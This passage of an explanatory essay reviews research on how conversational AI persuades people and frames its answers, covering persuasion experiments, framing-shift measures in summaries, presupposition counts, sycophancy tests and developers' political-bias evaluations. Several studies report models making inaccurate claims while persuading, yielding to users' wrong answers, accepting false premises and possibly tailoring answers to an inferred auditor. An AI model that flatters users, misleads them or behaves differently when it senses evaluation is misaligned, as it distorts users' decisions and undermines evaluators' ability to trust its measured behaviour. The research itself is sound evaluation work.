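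The largest of these is a British study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In it, 76,977 adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the main conditions, the researchers told the model to argue for the position using one of eight randomly chosen strategies. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, more than any other strategy.

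One of the strategies, moral reframing, was close to framing. The speaker presents a position in terms of moral values the listener already holds. This did significantly worse than the basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a political campaigning technique that relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories. Giving the model personal information about the participant added only about 0.4 points on average.

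Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each conversation and found that conversations with more of them tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion, and differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in effect across all the conditions they tested. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

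A later comparison with human experts is consistent with this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 competitive debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the returning debaters still trailed it by 4.1 points.

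The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at roughly human length and speed. Its messages were normally 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Under the restrictions, the AI made an average of about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points, and their sense that it understood them fell by about 7.

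These effects are large but fade. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

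The third study removed possible causes one at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and to rate how confident they were that it was true. A GPT-4 model then argued against it. The main experiment had 1,290 participants and eight versions of the procedure, of which these five bear most directly on the question:

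| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| Standard: the model argues against the theory | 10.9 |
| The model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The model keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model has instructions to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

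Removing the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference, but removing the facts reduced the effect by about two thirds. Without the facts, the model still described the theory as false, but it turned to analogies, stories and appeals to feeling. In conversations about the 11 September 2001 attacks, for instance, it prompted participants to think of the victims and first responders.

The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so persuasive intent may still have had a modest effect. Costello and colleagues also point out that the instruction to avoid facts removed several things at once, including sources and precise detail. And the model told to inform still gave facts and counterarguments against the theory, so it was not neutral. The result means that an assistant's instructions are a poor guide to its influence, because a model told only to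 inform can change minds as much as one told to persuade if it offers the same evidence.

In the version where participants knew the model's aim in advance, most of the fall in belief remained. This counts against the idea that the conversations worked by concealment, but it is a partial test of disclosure because participants were not told about the model's methods.

These studies do not rule out an effect of framing alongside that of facts, because a model that argues for one side chooses its facts for that side. Twenty true statements about the new city's economy would inform the user, but they would also keep the whole conversation on the career and leave out the partner. In the weights-and-values model, the user's values and weights could both change, but these studies report attitudes, not weights. None of them compared a one-sided set of facts with a balanced set of the same size.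 Costello and colleagues list the selection and framing of evidence among the things future experiments should vary separately.

Relying on facts also doesn't settle whether the influence was manipulative. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making many claims was persuasive in the comparison with human experts. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that convinces a particular person. But people may also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. If so, making many claims exploits a mental shortcut, even when every claim is true. The same study found that participants were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. People who can't tell which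 claims are false may be responding to quantity as much as to evidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written about framing

Two leading developers have published documents on how their models should behave, and both mention this kind of influence. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of such steering include selective emphasis, omitting certain viewpoints, concealing relevant facts and psychological manipulation.

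Under the same document's rule against sycophancy, the factual content of an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases it, and the assistant should not change its stance merely to agree with the user. The two job answers would not break the part about facts, because they contain the same three facts. They might break the part about stance if the assistant gave the growth answer because the user had said they wanted to leave.

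Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models counts false impressions as deception when Claude creates them intentionally through technically true statements or selective framings. It allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame things with compassion, as long as this does not mislead. An assistant could therefore remind a user who regrets turning down a new job that there were good reasons to stay in their current one, but it could not suggest that the new job was bad if it was not.

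The constitution tells Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency. It also says that influencing someone in a way Claude would not be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign of manipulation. This resembles the disclosure test, except that the model applies it to itself, so it can only work for influence that the model can recognise.

Both documents describe the worst cases in terms of purpose. The Model Spec refers to an agenda, and the constitution to impressions created intentionally, but an assistant can steer users without either. For example, it might merely have picked up the phrase "the natural next step" from writing about careers. The assistant would have no agenda, and the phrase might create no impression that anyone could prove false, but the phrase could still lead thousands of users to give their careers more weight.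 The constitution's default of balanced information comes closer to covering this, but it applies to contested questions, and few people would think of a private decision about a job as one.

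## Measuring frames and assumptions in the text of AI answers

Anyone who collects enough of an assistant's answers can check whether they favour growth over stability, regardless of what the developer intended. An evaluator can compare a summary with its source, count the assumptions an answer introduces, or ask readers to name the frame it uses. Each method detects different features of the text, so an answer can look slanted by one method and balanced by another.

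### Comparing a summary with its source

Framing is easiest to measure in summaries, because the original text provides a baseline. A framing shift is a change of frame between a source text and its AI-written version. To measure it, an evaluator labels the frame of each source and each summary, then calculates the share of pairs whose labels differ. If 200 of 1,000 summaries have a different label from their source, the framing-shift rate is 20%.

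Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) applied this measure in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They collected 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, and had language models summarise them. They then instructed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the framing of each text as positive, negative or neutral, and to answer with only the label.

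The average rate depends on the version of the paper. The published abstract, from December 2025, gives 26.42%. An earlier version, which Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) released in July as *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives 21.86%. The July version covered four models, whose rates ranged from 14.5% to 34.5% on the reviews and from 21.9% to 26.2% on the interviews. In September, Alessa and colleagues added two newer models at the request of a peer reviewer:

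| Model | Amazon reviews | Interviews | Where the rates appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% | July version |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14.9% | 22.1% | July version |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.5% | 21.9% | July version |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% | July version |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% | Reply to reviewer |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% | Reply to reviewer |

UC San Diego's press release *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists the same six models for the published paper, and these twelve rates average 26.42%. The added models therefore raised the published figure. All six models are small or old by 2026 standards, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants. But the two newest models shifted the interviews most, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

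A model can have a high rate without leaning in one direction. From the July version's breakdown, one can calculate that GPT-3.5-turbo made 7.9% of the reviews more positive and 8.1% more negative, so it barely leaned either way despite its 16% rate. Phi-3-mini leaned towards the negative, making 10.7% of the reviews more positive and 23.8% more negative, mostly by turning positive reviews into neutral summaries. On the interviews, all four models leaned towards the positive, by between 1.3 and 6.6 percentage points. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, at no more than 4% of the reviews and 1% of the interviews for any model. These rates describe only the text, but the researchers also ran an experiment on whether such changes affect what people buy.

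Some of the measured shifts may be labelling errors. To check the judge, Alessa and colleagues had it estimate the star ratings of 500 Amazon reviews from their text, counting one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. The judge was right 92% of the time. If it was equally accurate on originals and summaries, and its errors on the two were independent, it would give them different labels about 15% of the time even if every summary preserved the sentiment perfectly. That is roughly the entire rate of shifts measured for three of the models on the reviews. The errors are probably not independent, because a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is hard to label in the same way. The true share of false shifts is therefore likely to be lower, by an unknown amount. An evaluator could estimate it by having the judge label reviews and paraphrases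 that people had already confirmed keep the same sentiment.

The choice of reviews may also matter. The July version describes them as a random sample, but Alessa and colleagues told the peer reviewers that they had picked the 1,000 longest reviews within a length limit. Long reviews probably contain more mixed opinions, which are hard to sum up in one label.

### Why sentiment is a weak proxy for framing

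An example from the July version shows the difficulty. A customer praises a tablet's apps and custom homepages and reports still enjoying it most of the time, but returns it because it has too little storage. GPT-3.5-turbo's summary mentions the apps and the customisation, lists the faults and ends with the return. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the measure counts a framing change. But the customer returned the tablet and wrote "I am disappointed", so the summary may represent the customer's verdict better than the label "neutral" does.

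Sentiment can change while the frame stays the same. "This job is an exciting chance to advance" is positive, and "Turning this job down would leave your career at a standstill" is negative, but both judge the offer by what it does for the user's career. Conversely, an answer about the excitement of a promotion and one about the joy of living near old friends would both count as positive, though they favour opposite decisions.

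A developer could improve a model's score without making its summaries more balanced. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of reducing the problems they had measured. Making negative words less likely gave Llama-3-8B its lowest framing-shift rate on the reviews, but the rate fell only from 14.5% to 13.6%. That difference of nine reviews in a thousand is too small to separate from labelling errors. This method could also make fair criticism sound milder. Instructing a model to avoid framing bias was not reliable either. With that instruction, Llama-3.2-3B's rate on the reviews rose from 14.9% to 24.0%.

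The same researchers also used a measure closer to emphasis. They split each source into three equal parts and scored the summary's similarity to each, with a maximum score of 1. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if it scored more than 0.05 higher for the beginning than for the middle. They found this in 5.94% of cases in the July version and 10.12% in the published one. The measure does not depend on sentiment, but it assumes that a good summary draws equally on every part of a text. The researchers defended this assumption for interviews by arguing that all parts are equally valid. The editor handling the peer review replied that if this were true, there would be no point in summarising interviews.

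### Counting questionable presuppositions

Neither measure captures presuppositions, the claims a text takes for granted. An evaluator can mark each presupposition in a set of answers, decide which are questionable, and report how many there are per thousand words. In *ChatGPT for President!*, Garassino and colleagues did this by hand for political speeches. They took two speeches each by Emmanuel Macron and Marine Le Pen in France and Giorgia Meloni and Elly Schlein in Italy, and had ChatGPT-4 write a counterpart to each. They told the model to imagine that it was the politician at a rally, gave it the opening lines of the real speech, and asked it to continue for about 4,000 characters on immigration or the European Union.

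The researchers counted only what they call potentially manipulative presuppositions, which present questionable or possibly false content as already known. *Politicians vs ChatGPT*, by Garassino, Masia and colleagues (2024), illustrates the distinction with two examples from Italian politicians. One mentioned the absence of international tourism during the 2020 lockdowns, which presupposed something that statistics could confirm. The other mentioned the Italian people's lack of freedom, which presupposed a political opinion.

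Two of the researchers marked presuppositions in the speeches separately, discussed their disagreements, and discarded any cases they could not settle, which left 278. ChatGPT's speeches contained more presuppositions for their length than the politicians' did, and the presuppositions were less varied. Verbs of change and definite phrases accounted for over 80% of those in ChatGPT's speeches and about 65% of those in the politicians'.

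The researchers also counted uses of six common verbs, including those for "defend", "protect" and "build", that carried such a presupposition. They found 51 in about 29,600 characters of ChatGPT's text and 18 in about 43,100 characters of the politicians' text. Allowing for length, ChatGPT used the verbs this way about four times as often. The gap varied greatly between politicians. ChatGPT's imitations of Schlein contained 17 cases and her own speeches 2, while its imitations of Macron contained 13 and his own speeches 10.

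Many of ChatGPT's cases came from stock phrases that it adapted to each politician. Its version of Le Pen called for building a Europe that listens to its peoples, which suggests that the present one does not. Its versions of Macron and Schlein wanted to build a stronger or fairer Europe. The model mostly used presuppositions to take a position, while the politicians often also used them to attack opponents. Garassino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model less adversarial could explain the difference, but they could not test this without access to the model's training data.

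The study shows that a model can produce many questionable presuppositions when asked for a campaign speech. It does not show how many an assistant uses when asked for advice, and rally speeches are probably an extreme case. The 278 cases also come from only 16 texts, so a phrase repeated in one text can have a large effect on the totals. *Politicians vs ChatGPT* had already reported a higher frequency of such presuppositions in speeches by ChatGPT-3.5, but its prompt included an instruction to be persuasive. The later study's prompt had no such instruction and the result was similar, so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

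The weakest step is deciding what counts as questionable. The speech ChatGPT wrote in Macron's name mentions "the rise of populism", which some readers would see as a plain fact and others as a partisan complaint. The researchers did not measure agreement for this step. They also discarded the cases they could not settle, which may have removed some of the assumptions readers disagree about most.

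### Having people or a model name the frame

The most direct method is to give readers a set of answers and a codebook, which is a list of possible frames with a rule for applying each. For the job question, the codebook might offer "career growth", "household security", "both" and "neither". Its rule could be that "career growth" applies when an answer treats advancement as the main goal, even if it also lists the drawbacks. This method produces a label for each answer and a measure of how well the readers agree.

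Coders need to look at more than word choice. In *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, Voitl and Roth (2026) take a guide that the media-criticism group Project Censored wrote for journalism and apply it to AI summaries. The guide covers the choice of sources, the language and the missing context. Their essay is advocacy, and they do not test whether two people using the guide would reach the same conclusion, but an evaluator could turn each point in the guide into a codebook question.

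The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of answers to which two coders give the same label, but this can mislead when one label is very common. Suppose that two coders each label 90 of 100 answers "growth" and 10 "stability", and that they agree on 84. If they had handed out the same numbers of labels at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

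Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Although the coders agreed on 84% of the answers overall, they agreed on only two of the answers that either of them called "stability".

Gwet's AC1, another index of agreement, uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement than kappa when one label dominates, and gives 0.80 for the same data. Researchers should therefore report the full table of labels, or at least both indexes. Garassino and colleagues reported both indexes when they coded the purpose of each presupposition, such as criticism or praise. For ChatGPT's imitations of Macron and Schlein, kappa was 0.65 and AC1 was 0.96.

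Their results also suggest that coders will find it harder to agree on frame labels than on grammatical ones. Kappa between the two coders ranged from 0.82 to 0.97 for the word or construction that triggered each presupposition, but from 0.43 to 0.78 for the presupposition's purpose. Labeling a frame, such as deciding whether an answer treats a career as the main goal, is more like identifying a purpose than identifying a trigger.

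Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model instead. Alessa and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 matched people's judgments of answers 85% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81% of the time. That is encouraging, but those judgments were about the general quality of answers, not their frames. Alessa and colleagues' own figure of 92% for GPT-4o-mini is also not corrected for chance agreement. If 80% of the 500 reviews had four or five stars, a model that labeled every review "positive" would have scored 80%.

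A judge can also share the slant it is supposed to detect. One peer reviewer objected that GPT-4o-mini might miss the same problems as the models it was judging if they had similar training. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had followed good practice by choosing a different, more powerful model as the judge and checking it against star ratings. Star ratings are a useful check on sentiment because customers supply them independently, but they would not reveal whether a judge's labels relied on the assumption that careers have natural next steps. Such a judge might label the growth answer neutral every time. A second judge with the same assumption would give the same labels, so even a kappa of 1 would not expose the problem.

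Human coders can share assumptions as well, which is a reason to recruit them from different backgrounds. An evaluator can test either kind of judge with pairs of answers that lean equally in opposite directions. For example, the evaluator could write several pairs in which one answer favours moving and the other favours staying, then ask people who have faced the decision to confirm that the two are equally strong. A judge that repeatedly flagged only the answers in favour of staying would itself be slanted. The test does not require a perfectly neutral judge, but it detects only the kinds of slant that the evaluator thought to include.

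### One answer under all three methods

Suppose that the user wrote: "I've been offered a job in another city. It pays 15% more, rent is 10% higher, and my partner would have to find new work. Should I take it?" The assistant replied with the growth answer. A careful evaluator might annotate it like this:

| Part of the answer | Sentiment | What it takes for granted | What a frame coder might note |
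|---|---|---|---|
| "The new job pays 15% more" | Positive | There is a new job (the user said so) | The gain comes first |
| "it is the natural next step in your career" | Positive | A career has a natural next step (questionable) | Advancement is the goal |
| "Rent is 10% higher, which will take up part of the raise" | Negative | There is a raise (the user said so) | The cost only reduces a gain |
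| "your partner will need to find new work" | Negative | Nothing the user did not say | A task to complete, not a reason to stay |
| "Ask early on how the company decides on promotions" | Neutral | The company promotes people (questionable) | The advice concerns advancement |
| "so that you get the most out of the move" | Positive | The user will move (questionable) | The decision is already made |

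The user's message is neutral. The answer has three positive parts, two negative ones and a neutral one, so a judge that had to pick a single label could reasonably call it neutral too, which would mean no framing shift. Counting presuppositions turns up three questionable assumptions. A frame coder would probably choose "career growth" because of the order of the facts and the advice about promotion.

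The count and the frame coder measure different things, although their results seem to agree here. If the assistant wrote "this is a promotion" instead of "it is the natural next step in your career", the count would fall to two and the frame would hardly change. The stability answer also contains questionable assumptions but favours the opposite choice, so an evaluator who compared the two answers' counts would learn little about which one favours moving.

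Frame coding captures more than the other methods, but it also depends most on the coder's judgment. A second coder who noticed that the answer mentions both drawbacks might choose "both". The two coders could resolve their disagreement by looking at the table, so it helps to ask coders to mark the passages that support their labels. When the methods disagree, a third reader can use those passages to check the coding.

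### Choosing a baseline

The user's message is a natural baseline in the example, but it contains only three facts, so any useful answer will go beyond it. For instance, advising the user to ask about moving costs would be an unobjectionable departure from the message.

A source text works best as a baseline when the task is to convey somebody else's view. Alessa and colleagues argued that a summary of a review should keep the customer's judgment, and the editor agreed that changing its sentiment is arguably always bad. The case is weaker for an interview, because a summary has to leave things out. A peer reviewer pointed out that without human-written summaries, nobody can tell whether the models change the framing more than people do. The researchers accepted this, but replied that human summaries are not feasible at the scale on which companies use these models, so the question is whether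 the models' changes are acceptable. That is a fair answer for a company deciding whether to use a model, but it does not help a reader judge whether 26% is unusual.

When there is no source text, an evaluator has several other options:

- An encyclopedia article provides a public text that many people have checked. It suits a question about a historical event better than a private decision, and its editors have also chosen what to include and what to put first.
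- A balanced list of considerations can be specific to the question. Somebody still has to decide what belongs on it, and giving each item equal space assumes that they are equally important.
- Answers from other models are cheap to collect and show whether one assistant is unusual. They cannot reveal a slant that all the models share.
- A mixed panel of readers can say which choice an answer seems to favour. The result depends on who is on the panel, and an average of zero may mean either that everyone found the answer balanced or that half the panel saw a slant each way.

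An assistant's own answers can serve as a baseline too, as when researchers compare its replies to matched prompts.

None of these baselines is neutral, so an evaluator who calls an assistant slanted may only be reporting that it differs from the text the evaluator prefers. Evaluators can still measure slant relative to a given baseline and compare assistants with each other. Suppose one assistant devotes 60% of its sentences about the job to career and the rest to the household. A careers adviser devotes 70% to career and a balanced list devotes 50%, so the assistant leans 10 points towards the household compared with the adviser and 10 points towards career compared with the list. If a second assistant devotes 45% to career, the first gives career 15 points more than the second, whichever baseline the evaluator uses.

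A difference between assistants, or between two versions of one assistant, can be a solid finding even when people disagree about what a balanced answer would look like, but only if the measure records the direction of the difference. A framing-shift rate does not record direction, so two models that each changed 15% of the labels in opposite directions would receive the same score.

The reply does not justify every claim evaluators want to make. They need only a consistent measure to say "this assistant gives career 15 points more space than that one", but they need to argue for a particular baseline to say "this assistant gives career too much space". For a summary of a review, the argument is that the summary should represent the customer. For a decision about a job, the argument would have to start from what the user cares about, which the user in the example has not said.

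## Tracing a frame to the user, the model or the deployed product

Many users say what they care about, and an assistant may take its frame from them. To find out whether a frame came from the user, the model or the company running the product, an evaluator has to change one possible source at a time and see whether the frame changes.

### Crossing users' wordings with models

In a crossed design, the evaluator puts every version of a question to every model. For the job offer, the facts would stay the same, but the user would say they wanted to stay, express no preference, or say they wanted to leave. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so the evaluator collects many answers for each combination and records how often they use the growth frame. The results for two imaginary assistants might look like this:

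| Share of growth answers | User wants to stay | No preference | User wants to leave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Assistant B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | 65% | 55% |

The user part is how far the answers move with the user's wording, averaged over the assistants. Here it ranges from 10 points below the overall average of 55% to 10 points above. The model part is how far the assistants differ, averaged over the wordings, and here it is 5 points either side of that average. For assistant A and a user who wants to leave, the average plus both parts gives a prediction of 55 + 10 + 5 = 70%. The table shows 80%, and the remaining 10 points are the interaction, which is how differently the assistants respond to the same change in wording.

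To compare the parts, the evaluator squares each part's deviations and adds them up over the six cells. The sums are 400 for the user part, 150 for the model part and 400 for the interaction, or 42%, 16% and 42% of the variation. An interaction this large makes the averages misleading. The user's wording moves the answers by 20 points on average, but it moves assistant A's answers by 40 points and assistant B's answers not at all.

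The split measures only differences between cells, so it cannot reveal a slant that both assistants share. If both gave the growth answer 20 points more often in every cell, all three parts would stay the same.

Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026), in *AfriSyCo*, used this kind of arithmetic to study two features of a user's message. They took 1,415 cases in which an open model had correctly answered a multiple-choice question in one of six African languages, then sent it a follow-up message that named a wrong option. The message either suggested the option or stated that it was correct, and it either did or did not ask the model to verify the answer independently. This is how often the models chose the wrong option:

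| | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| User suggests the wrong option | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| User states that it is correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

Asking the model to verify lowered the rate by 27 points after a suggestion but by only 8 after a confident statement. Changing both features at once would have hidden this interaction. The effect of stating rather than suggesting also ranged from 9.2 to 47.0 points across models and from 20.1 to 42.5 points across three phrasings of the messages. In one test of a Qwen model in Twi, a paraphrase cut the rate from 70.8% to 4.2%. An evaluator therefore needs to test several phrasings of "I want to leave", because a result from one may not apply to the others.

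### How far models take over the user's frame

In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested the same user wordings on nine open models from four families. They collected 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated household robotics, and wrote 54,756 questions about them. Experts determined the right answers, so the researchers could measure how often a frame led a model to a wrong one.

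The frame could enter a question at three levels. In one legal example, a person asks how to file a small claim against a national chain whose local shop has closed, and the correct category for the question is "courts". At the root level, the question names an answer, as in "Is this a consumer question?" At the propositional level, the question is neutral but comes with a premise that favours one answer, such as the person's dissatisfaction with the shop. The global level combines such a premise with a question that names an answer.

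On neutral multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55–62% of the time. Averaged over the three levels, accuracy was 70–90% when the frame favoured the right answer and 48–62% when it favoured a wrong one. The models differed most at the root level:

| Accuracy at the root level | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 points |
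| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 points |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6.3 points |

The two Llama models differ by only about 5 points on average, but the question's wording affects the smaller one far more. The larger one is less accurate when the question names the right answer, perhaps because it is less inclined to agree with any suggestion.

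When the question was neutral, misleading premises did little harm. Accuracy was between 67% and 85%, higher than with no premise. This may be because even a misleading premise draws attention to real details of the case. Framing had a small effect in the robot simulations, which used GPT-4.1 mini. The robot completed 55% of its task on average under helpful framing and 52% under misleading framing.

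Kim and colleagues also report a strict score, which counts a case only if the model answers every version of the question correctly. All nine models scored zero on the yes-or-no questions. The test is severe because each case had about 63 versions. A model that answered each version correctly 99% of the time would pass only 53% of cases if its errors were independent. But the models' average accuracy on these questions was only 52–61%, when guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, strict scores ranged from 1.4% to 35.2%.

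These results show that naming an answer in a question can lead a model to give that answer. They are weaker evidence that the same happens when models give advice, because the models could write only a few words and every case had a right answer.

Sieker and colleagues tested whether models would challenge a false presupposition. They wrote 1,104 prompts in German, each of which took for granted that a politician had been active at a rival party's conference. One asked whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, gave a speech at the Christian Democrats' conference. Each model answered every prompt three times, and human annotators sorted the answers:

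| Model | Rejected the assumption | Accepted it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.1% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 50.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.4% | 91.5% | 6.1% |

The paper's text gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, which does not fit the other figures in its table. The choice of model mattered a great deal. The researchers made the assumptions blatantly false so that a person would be expected to reject them. A user's assumption that a career has a natural next step is much more plausible, so these rejection rates may overstate how often the same models would question it. All three models are also old by late 2026.

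Users can also pass on a frame by stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) varied how the user expressed the same content. They turned each of 40 debatable questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta, into ten statements. Some were plain statements, while others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced", or attributed the view to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two models scored the responses for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15.

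Responses to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and those to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, or about 3.6 points on the scale. Sycophancy rose from plain statements to beliefs to convictions, and was higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes". GPT-4o was the most sycophantic of the three models. Part of the gap between questions and statements probably follows from the definition of sycophancy, because a question gives a model no opinion to agree with. The rise from statements to convictions is better evidence that models respond to how committed the user sounds.

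In the same study, using a separate model to rewrite the user's statement as a question before the answering model saw it reduced sycophancy more than telling the answering model not to be sycophantic. *SWAY* (2026) found that a plain instruction against sycophancy worked unevenly across models and made some worse. On its *Ask Don't Tell* page, the UK AI Security Institute recommends that developers add an instruction to rephrase users' statements as questions, and that users ask "Is X true?" instead of saying they believe X.

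For the job offer, "I'm convinced I should take it" would become "Should I take it?" But rewriting "I feel stuck here" in the same way could remove information a good adviser would want. A model with a low sycophancy score can still keep the user's frame, for example by advising against the job while treating the decision as one about career progress.

### The developers' tests of political slant

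Anthropic and OpenAI have both used matched prompts to look for political slant in their models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposing political sides, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two answers were equally engaged, detailed and well supported. The test also recorded how often the models refused and how often they acknowledged opposing views.

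| Model | Even-handedness score | Tested with a system prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. Anthropic included a model's system prompt when it was publicly available, and warns that these prompts can appreciably affect even-handedness. The scores therefore compare some models with system prompts to others without them. Llama 4's low score also depends partly on the judge. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5, as judge, sometimes passed a pair when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

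A model could score high and still adopt each user's frame. An assistant that argued enthusiastically for whatever each user wanted would treat both sides equally, so it could score 100%. The measure of opposing views is more likely to detect this. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

The test in OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is closer to a full crossed design because it includes a neutral version of each question. It has about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias. These include asymmetric coverage, which is close to emphasis framing, and user escalation, which is language that amplifies the user's slant.

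OpenAI found little or no bias when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, and moderate bias when they were charged. Charged liberal prompts affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. The worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But that figure covers responses on every subject, including recipes and code, so it does not measure how often answers about politics are slanted.

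Anthropic has continued to publish scores. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) says that Anthropic reported 99% for its 5.5 models in October. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many pairs Anthropic had used, which model had judged them or how uncertain the figure was. It ran a different test with 36 pairs, in which Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 were even-handed on 34 to 36. This sample is too small to check a claim of 99%, because a model that was even-handed 92% of the time would still be even-handed on all 36 pairs in about one of every 20 tests.

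A more general weakness of self-tests is that the developer chooses the prompts, the criteria and usually the judge. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed, and OpenAI built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them. A model could therefore reduce the slants its developer had thought of and keep the others. The companies also have a political interest in the results. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was publicising its neutrality while the Trump administration campaigned against "woke AI". Anthropic did release its prompts and the judge's instructions so that others could repeat the test, and it reported that two competitors' models scored slightly higher than its own.

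Outside tests have produced different results. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* describes a test in which the newspaper asked six models political questions and a reporter scored the answers. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and Anthropic's in 43%, while Google's presented both sides in 93%. The models had to answer in 30 words, which left little room for a second point of view, and judging by the percentages, the test had only about 30 questions.

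Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a much larger study, conducted before the Swedish election. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 issues and compared the resulting texts, just over 148,000 in total, with the positions of the parliamentary parties. The models did not clearly favour any party. GPT mostly wrote neutral texts, and Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

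The two results for OpenAI's models may both be right. A model can write balanced texts about Swedish politics and still give one-sided answers when an American newspaper asks for 30-word responses. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) adds that a model may adapt to the kind of person who seems to be asking, even when the prompt does not identify them. It recommends varying the asker's identity systematically and reporting how much the result changes.

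### Why the answers cannot reveal the source

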